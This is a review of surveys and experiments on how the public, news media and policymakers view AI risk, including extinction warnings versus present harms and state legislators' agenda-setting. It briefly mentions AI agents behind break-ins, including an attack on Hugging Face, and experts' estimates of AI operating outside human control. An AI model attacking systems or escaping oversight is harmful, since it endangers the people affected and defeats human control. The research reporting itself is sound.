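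The same poll asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73 per cent chose safety. Most people in the CBS poll, however, thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People can easily want both a slower pace and a lead over China when they aren't asked which matters more.

Most Democrats and most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said so, as did 68 per cent of respondents overall. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent said so in the spring, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

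But most people doubt that the government will do the job well. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67 per cent of 5,119 adults had not too much confidence, or none, in its ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These questions also do not show which laws people want. A person who says "too little" may want inspections of hiring software, limits on the most capable models, or a data centre moved somewhere else.

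### Opinion outside the United States

Faverio and Kikuchi note that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has compared them with. An American poll is therefore a poor guide to public opinion in general.

Still, the AI Monitor, an international survey (Ipsos, 2026), found people more nervous about AI than five years earlier in every national market it covered. Nearly all of the increase came in the survey's first year, when ChatGPT became widely available. This timing suggests that ChatGPT did more to make people nervous than the later quarrel between researchers, although the survey did not test the cause. Younger age groups were more nervous and less excited than older ones, much as in the American polls.

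### Concern and comprehension

People who fear a technology may know little about it, or may fear it because of what they know. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 48 per cent in February 2026. Yet when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people in March how much they felt they knew about AI, 34 per cent said "just some" and 19 per cent said "hardly anything". These figures measure how well informed people feel, which may be quite different from what they know.

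Pew's February survey also asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Of those surveyed, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Fewer than 1 in 200 named AI agents, the programs behind the break-ins that became public that summer. Polls about "AI" may therefore have mainly measured opinions of chatbots, at least before the Hugging Face attack made the news.

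Hearing more about AI shifts people's views in different directions. The table shows three groups from Annenberg's summer survey. "Heavy users" had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and "non-users" had not used it at all.

| Group | Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expected a negative effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | 89% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 91% | 29% |
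| Non-users | 53% | 54% |

Young adults and heavy users were about equally likely to have heard a fair amount about AI, but young adults were much more pessimistic. Non-users had heard the least and were the most pessimistic of the three groups. Some non-users may fear AI because they know little about it, and others may have learned enough to decide against using it, but the survey results can't be used to tell them apart.

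In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 Americans a short story about an imaginary chatbot called Waso to find out what people notice. They wrote 24 stories covering 12 ways in which generative AI, which produces text or images, can go wrong. In one, a cook asks Waso for recipes without nuts because a friend is allergic. Half the participants read only the opening of their story and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (in the cook's story, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal that contained nuts) and judged how likely it was in real life.

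People who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers, with about 27 per cent mentioning invented facts and 28 per cent poor-quality output. Few mentioned malicious use or companies' data collection, although both often appear in reports of real incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they run into themselves. A user who spots that a chatbot has invented a court case still cannot see whose work the developer took to train it. People who did not use generative AI brought up data collection more often, and one called the technology a product of "theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism".

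The missing items matter to both communities. The ethics community has complained about data collection for years, and misuse is one of the two routes to catastrophe that the safety community worries about. Misuse was the main worry in Quinnipiac's poll, but Quinnipiac named it in the question, while Li and colleagues left people to think of it themselves. Most of the stories also asked people to picture themselves using Waso, which the researchers acknowledge may have discouraged them from thinking about malicious users.

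The study has other limits. Its participants were unusually familiar with the technology, since 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of adults in a 2025 Pew survey. They joined through Prolific, a paid-survey website, after seeing an advertisement that mentioned generative AI. None of the 24 stories involved an AI system that escaped human control, so the study cannot show whether people understand why some researchers fear that.

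None of these surveys asked people what "AI safety" means or whether they could distinguish the two communities' claims. The phrase is ambiguous in ordinary speech, and a parent who wants safe AI may be thinking of a chatbot that encourages a child to harm herself rather than a superintelligence. The 86 per cent who told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, were therefore not necessarily siding with the safety community.

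No study appears to have isolated the effect of the split between AI safety and AI ethics on public understanding. The public may be confused by the disagreement among experts, or may hardly have noticed it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same account of the risks, but describing the disagreement to only one group, and then comparing what each group understood. The polls show only that large numbers of Americans have both sets of worries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disagreement has forced them to pick one.

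### What the news covers

Most people learn about AI risks from the news or from other people who follow it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 47,731 negative effects of AI described in 16,312 articles, and sorted these into six categories.

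Broad harms to society were the most common AI risks in the news, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. In North America, societal risks made up 50.9 per cent of mentions and existential risks 6.7 per cent. Extinction therefore did not dominate the news in those years by number of mentions, though a front-page story about it may leave a stronger impression than several short items about job losses.

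The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. Their sample also ends almost two years before the agent incidents and the calls for a slowdown, so the balance may have changed since.

The AI risks a news outlet covers also vary with its political leaning. In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at six countries. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about economic, social and environmental harm. This resembles the gap between Democrats and Republicans over inequality, though people also choose news that suits their existing opinions.

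British research on the same question has had mixed results. Allaham and colleagues cite Brennen's 2018 finding that left-leaning British outlets stressed discrimination, bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed the economy and national security. A few years later, Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

In both studies, Allaham and colleagues counted types of risk, but not the people journalists quoted or how often the news presented AI risk as a fight between two camps. Bender's complaint that reporters believe industry insiders too readily therefore still rests on individual examples.

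## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Polls show that many people worry about both extinction and present harms from AI, but they cannot show whether hearing about one weakens concern about the other. Testing this requires an experiment in which some people read a warning about extinction, others do not, and both groups then rate present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

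### Extinction headlines and ratings of present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand so that they could not choose convenient ones after seeing the results.

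In each experiment, three groups read five headlines, each with the story's opening lines, and a control group read none. One group read about AI as a catastrophe, one about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

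Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- "Likelihood" meant how likely the problem was to occur within ten years.
- "Impact" meant how significant the problem would be if it did occur.

In February they asked only about capability. They then realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they added questions about those in May and asked about all three in June.

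The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
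| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four p-values would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

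Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only the February estimate remains significant after adjustment. The one negative estimate, from May, deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that missed the significance threshold by 0.001. Present harms, such as a hiring program's mistakes, may simply seem smaller to people who have just read about human extinction.

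This fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The 95 per cent interval, calculated from the June estimate and its unadjusted p-value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely but a small one is still possible. The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This may be because participants rated one statement of each kind in May but all of them in June. Even the June control group therefore had a whole set of extinction scenarios to compare with present harms, which could have hidden an effect of the headlines.

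Still, the experiments are strong evidence that people go on caring about biased software after reading a few extinction headlines. In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated the present harms as more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

### Longer warnings and different messengers

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people more to read than five headlines. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they paid Prolific members $16.50 to read several pages of articles and answer questions before and after. The 97 people in the group they named "Doomsday" read about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

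Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if views changed as if they did not. After the Doomsday articles, the factor was about 147,000 in favour of a gloomier view of AI's effect on society and 37 in favour of lower confidence in safety testing. On whether AI will replace human workers, the factor was 7 in favour of no change. The questions about replacement were mostly about doctors and teachers, and some were about 10 to 20 years from now, so they are at best a rough stand-in for present harms.

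Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much blame each deserved for a harm. The Doomsday articles did not make them blame developers less, though the evidence for this is modest (a factor of 3.3). Another 718 people read about chatbots or recommendation systems in either humanlike or mechanical language, and the wording made little or no difference to their views. Both results weaken Ringer's argument that talk of machines with a will of their own helps companies escape responsibility. But Hou and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one sitting, and they caution that years of such language could still change people's views.

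A talk may persuade people more than an article does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin's paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

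Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have understated how much they knew beforehand.

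The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was around 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys, and no control group heard a different talk. Some may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Most importantly, the survey contained no question about present harms, so it shows that a warning can alarm people further but not whether it reduces their concern about those harms.

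A set of informal online polls, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, found much smaller shifts. Each participant read one of eleven arguments, including a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate of the danger, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it. The dummy argument was among the weakest at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, so many answers were probably little better than noise.

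In an earlier round with counterarguments printed below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Kestin's counterarguments did not have that effect at Harvard, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

In the AI Impacts polls, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, which may have reassured participants, whose initial estimates averaged 24 per cent.

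Executives' warnings also had mixed success in focus groups, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious tested scripts on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as reasons to take catastrophe seriously. This convinced the liberals fairly well, but not the conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Both sides then found the danger far more plausible, and many people were horrified.

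The August script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then covered the attack, and then catastrophe. Engagious had expected that discussing familiar problems first would build the trust needed to raise unfamiliar ones. Participants did not seem to treat the two kinds of warning as rivals, though Engagious did not test either alone. It had also changed other passages since July, including adding an admission that the risks sound like Hollywood, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement in August. To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers would have to change only the speaker's name.

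### Attention can fall while worry stays

In all these studies, researchers raised the subject and asked people for their opinions. Outside a study, people may hold an opinion for years and rarely think about it. Psychologists have examined this difference between holding an opinion and thinking about it with other threats. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one danger means less about the rest. The equivalent hypothesis about attention is that people can think about only so many threats at a time.

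The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test whether a new threat reduces people's attention to an existing one, and whether it reduces their worry about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco et al., 2023) found that as attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen et al., 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that they had become less concerned about the climate.

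If AI works the same way, one would expect Hoes and Gilardi's result even if the critics are right. Richards and his co-authors argued that extinction warnings use up attention, money and legislative time. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry, and their questions about present harms made every participant think about those harms. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas newspapers and foundations have to choose among risks because front-page space and budgets are limited.

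Critics complain that stories about extinction replace stories about discrimination, so the relevant comparison is between people who read extinction headlines and people who read headlines about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had a group for each and have published their data, so others can check how the two groups compare.

Hoes's own claim is weaker than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike language, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, which leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, institutional agendas or regulators' attention.

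Counts of news articles give some evidence on editors' choices. Existential risks were only a small part of the international coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT's release, Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks, while most articles about AI made no argument about risk. Extinction warnings did not push present harms out of the news in these samples, but nobody knows whether the same editors would have printed more articles on present harms without the open letters of 2023.

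Search data show a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly with the extinction statement of May 2023 but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a Californian teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. People search for many reasons, and the researchers call such data volatile. Still, a present harm drew far more search interest than two years of warnings about extinction had.

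### Why a frightening message may move few people to act

Trippenbach and his co-authors wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They write as members of the AI safety community who want laws against catastrophic risk, so they had little reason to hope that messages about extinction would do badly.

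A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

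Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. The abstract slightly exaggerates in calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", since it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants, so some people evidently respond to warnings of catastrophe that involve a familiar weapon.

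This method ranks messages but does not measure how well each one works. Suppose 90 of 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 85 after reading about children and 80 after reading about extinction. Most would pick extinction if asked for the weakest message, so it would finish last even though 80 people would sign after reading it. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could write about extinction. One odd message about a chatbot therapist was enough to lower the ranking of the whole mental health theme.

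Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI.

Their article also says there was no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but later polls have made that claim partly out of date. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports an October 2026 poll in which at least 60 per cent of likely voters in each of three states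 agreed that AI could eventually threaten human survival. An advocacy group for AI regulation helped to run that poll.

People can believe in a danger and still give it low priority, so high concern does not refute the message test. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent expected extinction but did not list AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who expected it and did. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely to prioritise AI (roughly 1 in 14) than other voters (about 1 in 18).

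Voters who don't name AI as a top issue may still care about it. A voter who can name only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because they affect her this month and she knows what she wants a politician to do about them. It is much harder to say what one person should do about superintelligence.

An experiment on a present harm produced a similar gap between belief and action. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers told some parents that unrestricted AI tools could weaken quantitative skills in the long run. These parents came to believe it, while a control group still thought the tools helped. The warning had almost no effect on demand for the tools, but it increased support for restrictions that would apply to everyone. Parents may fear that a child who goes without AI will fall behind classmates who use it, and so prefer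 a common rule to abstaining alone.

The low priority of AI as a whole also suggests the two communities may be competing less with each other than with other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 26 per cent of Americans rejected the extinction statement. In a group of people who rejected it, 36 per cent said other priorities mattered more, and they mentioned climate change particularly often.

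### A test of displacement over time

A better experiment would follow people for a year and measure attention as well as worry. Researchers could recruit a probability sample, divide it at random into four groups and send each person eight news stories a month:

| Group | Stories on present harms | Stories on extinction | Stories on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
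| Extinction only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each month, participants would say in their own words what the government should do about AI before seeing any question that mentioned a particular risk, so their answers would show what was on their minds. They would then rate both kinds of risk, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. At the end of the year, each would receive $10 and could keep it or give it to a charity that helps victims of biased automated decisions. The donations would show whether participants acted on their concern when it cost them money.

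Suppose that half of the people who read only about present harms gave the money away, compared with 40 per cent of those who read only extinction warnings. If half of those who read both kinds of story also gave it away, the lower figure would be due to the missing stories about present harms, not to the warnings. If only 40 per cent of those who read both gave it away, extinction warnings would be displacing concern even when coverage of present harms stayed the same.

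The researchers would need about 1,600 people per group at the end of the year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 50 to 45 per cent. If a third dropped out, they would have to start with about 9,600 people in total. Participants would also see other news, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding stories to what they already see.

Researchers could study unexpected events, as Sisco and colleagues did with the pandemic, because they can't randomly assign newspapers to a year of extinction warnings. They would count each newspaper's weekly articles on present harms, rather than those articles' share of AI coverage, for months before and after an event such as the Hugging Face disclosure, and compare the later counts with the earlier trend. They would also have to record other big stories in the same weeks, because an election, for example, can reduce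 coverage of both kinds of AI risk.

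## How policymakers form views about AI risk

Few American voters treat AI as a priority, so politicians are fairly free to decide which AI risks deserve action, and their decisions depend a lot on who manages to reach them.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems gain policymakers' attention and others do not. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe an experiment on how this works for AI. In late 2021 they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators, picking one of six emails for each office at random. The emails had three kinds of content:

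- Narrative emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error.
- Expert emails contained neutral information about AI, with a fact sheet.
- Control emails contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

Schiff and Schiff also varied how the emails framed the issue. Some stressed economic and technological competition, and others stressed ethics and society. The emails came with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

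An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many engaged with the control emails. If 100 in every 1,000 did, about 130 in every 1,000 engaged with each of the other types of email, and if 10 did, about 13 engaged with each of the others.

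Ethical framing did as well as economic framing, and Schiff and Schiff write in an article for the London School of Economics that this was true regardless of party. Campaigners against biased software could evidently get clicks without mentioning China. But none of the framings included extinction or loss of control, so the experiment cannot show whether legislators respond more to the AI ethics community or to the AI safety community. It also took place about a year before ChatGPT came out.

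In the same article, the researchers call narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they did not measure persuasion. A legislator might click on the story of Williams's arrest because she already distrusts face recognition, or because she supports it and wants to know what its critics say. The click may also be an aide's, since aides read much of a politician's email. To find out whether the emails changed anyone's mind, the researchers would have had to ask recipients for their opinions or track their votes.

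Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, and Schiff and Schiff see it as a dilemma that the legislators with the least access to information are the hardest to reach.

### What changes a legislator's position

Experiments on other subjects suggest that policymakers' positions are harder to change than their attention. In the four experiments in *Limits of Lobbying*, three lobbyists gave policy expertise to legislators in two states. The researchers found no evidence that the lobbyists influenced the legislators' positions on two public measures. But the same expertise did influence legislators when a legislative staffer provided it. The researchers conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious about it when it comes from a lobbyist.

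Adam Zelizer also measured legislators' positions rather than their clicks. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he recalls working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met with about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare support for each bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not.

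Researchers could use Zelizer's design to test the distraction hypothesis. They would brief a random half of a legislature on the risk of extinction from AI, then count how many members of each half went on to sponsor bills about biased hiring software or surveillance. If fewer members of the briefed half did so, critics would have the direct evidence they have lacked so far.

### Whether politicians follow public discussion

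Politicians may also pick up their concerns from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for evidence of this on Twitter (now X). He collected 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He used keyword lists to find posts about innovation, ethics, or competition with countries such as China.

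The table shows how much more Congress posted in weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher (roughly how far a typical week is from the average).

| Subject of the posts | Congress's usual posts per week | Extra posts by Congress | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
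| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics. The finding on AI in general is fairly solid. When Congress posted more, public posting rose by less than 3 per cent, so the influence does not seem to run mainly from Congress to the public. He got similar results when he used posts from earlier weeks to predict later ones, but he warns that an outside event could have prompted both groups to post.

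The contrast between innovation and ethics is weaker because it rests on a difference of 0.2 posts per week, which could easily be chance. The people who post under #AI are also an unusual group. Schiff suspects that they differ from the academics and campaigners who worry about AI ethics, and many are probably enthusiasts or people with something to sell.

Congress became much more interested in ethics over those three years. The share of its AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Something other than the hashtag must have drawn members' attention. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concludes that experts mainly drove the early agenda. He also found that policymakers' interest in ethics was partly superficial, because they tended to treat it as secondary to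 economic innovation and rivalry with other countries.

### How AI becomes a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed the email experiment with a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They invited 7,355 people, and 129 offices answered, or about 2 per cent. Legislators who answer questions about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Republicans were somewhat over-represented, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

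| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so any percentage for them could be off by 15 points. Even so, the gaps between the parties over police and weapons are too wide to be due to chance. The parties agreed that AI was risky in general but disagreed when a question involved an issue they already fought about.

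Jacobson and her co-authors found the same pattern in records of debates over four state laws. They identified four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

How a problem is defined can affect whether legislators agree to regulate it. In 2019, Idaho legislators debated a bill to regulate software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which other legislators disputed. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept one for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

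The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, also helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. These companies lose business when courts use software to release people without bail. A lobby can therefore push for AI regulation for reasons that have nothing to do with either the AI safety or the AI ethics community.

Witnesses may have influenced how Colorado legislators voted on AI. When legislators considered rules on insurers' use of AI in 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on face recognition, only two witnesses opposed them, and some Republicans voted in favour.

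Jacobson and colleagues see academics as a possible bridge between the parties. Their survey partly supports this, since legislators from both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications. But the Colorado debates differed in other ways too. The insurance industry was well organised, but the face recognition company that testified had little lobbying experience. The face recognition bill also covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to debate as an ordinary crime issue. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of move "subsystem shopping", where campaigners attach an issue to whichever policy area gives them the best chance.

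The study covered only bills that became law, so it left out debates in which party conflict stopped a bill from passing. It also questions whether early agreement was as deep as it looked. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 requirement that employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race. Republicans may have accepted the mild 2019 rule to avoid a strict one, while Democrats may have hoped it would lead to stricter rules later.

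The ethics community's best-known subject, racial discrimination, was also the one most likely to split the parties, which puts the community in an awkward position. Campaigners can win more votes by talking about transparency, but in Idaho this meant losing the protection against bias. Extinction was not a partisan issue in these debates. That may have made both parties more willing to listen to the safety community, at least until one of them adopts its cause.

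### What officials believe

Local US officials became more worried about AI at about the time the AI safety and AI ethics communities began to argue in public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect overall by 2100 rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Most of that increase was among Republicans, whose support rose from 43 to 68 per cent.

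ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but so did the open letter calling for a pause, and the extinction statement appeared at the end of May 2023. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. Whatever caused the change, officials' concerns over the two surveys looked more like the ethics community's list than like a fear of rogue machines:

- 83 per cent expected more surveillance.
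- 69 per cent expected more misinformation.
- 64 per cent expected data to become less secure.
- 48 per cent expected fewer jobs in their area, against 17 per cent who expected more.

On policy, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, 72 per cent supported regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", and 52 per cent favoured audits of hiring software for bias. The question about regulation combines the demands of the AI safety and AI ethics communities, so nobody can tell which of the three words people were agreeing with. A mayor could have said yes because they wanted fair welfare software or because they feared a runaway superintelligence.

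Just over half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 21 per cent answered "don't know" when asked about its effect on bias and discrimination. Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about policies than about what AI would do, much as the state legislators did.

National security specialists are more focused on catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Eighty-seven per cent worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the project. The researchers invited 350 people through professional contacts and personal recommendations, which they warn may have produced a group unusually interested in AI risk.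 The last answers arrived on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that event does not explain the respondents' alarm.

Seventy-two per cent of the specialists surveyed put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the three biggest threats from AI to US national security, and 39 per cent included people gradually handing over control to AI systems. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 per cent.

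Their estimates for extreme disasters were much lower. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. These answers are compatible with the 33 per cent figure, which covers any case of AI operating outside human control, including an agent that escapes for a week before someone shuts it down. The 33 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an extreme disaster.

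The foreword to the same study makes a similar exaggeration when it states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Of the 111 respondents, 56 gave a usable answer to both questions, and 61 per cent of those, about 34 people, put the risk at or above their limit. About nine of the 34 put it in the same range as their limit rather than above it.

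On present harms, 52 per cent of the specialists wanted a firm ban on AI in mass surveillance, even though their profession uses surveillance. This was the least popular of the proposed bans. By comparison, 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Evidence about Congress is patchier. In one informal analysis, a blogger had one language model collect every member's public statements on AI and another score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, and only about 20 seemed to take human-level AI seriously. Members of both parties often raised competition with China, while most of those who worried most about existential risk were Democrats. The scores are noisy, and a member who has made no speeches about AI may still have firm opinions.

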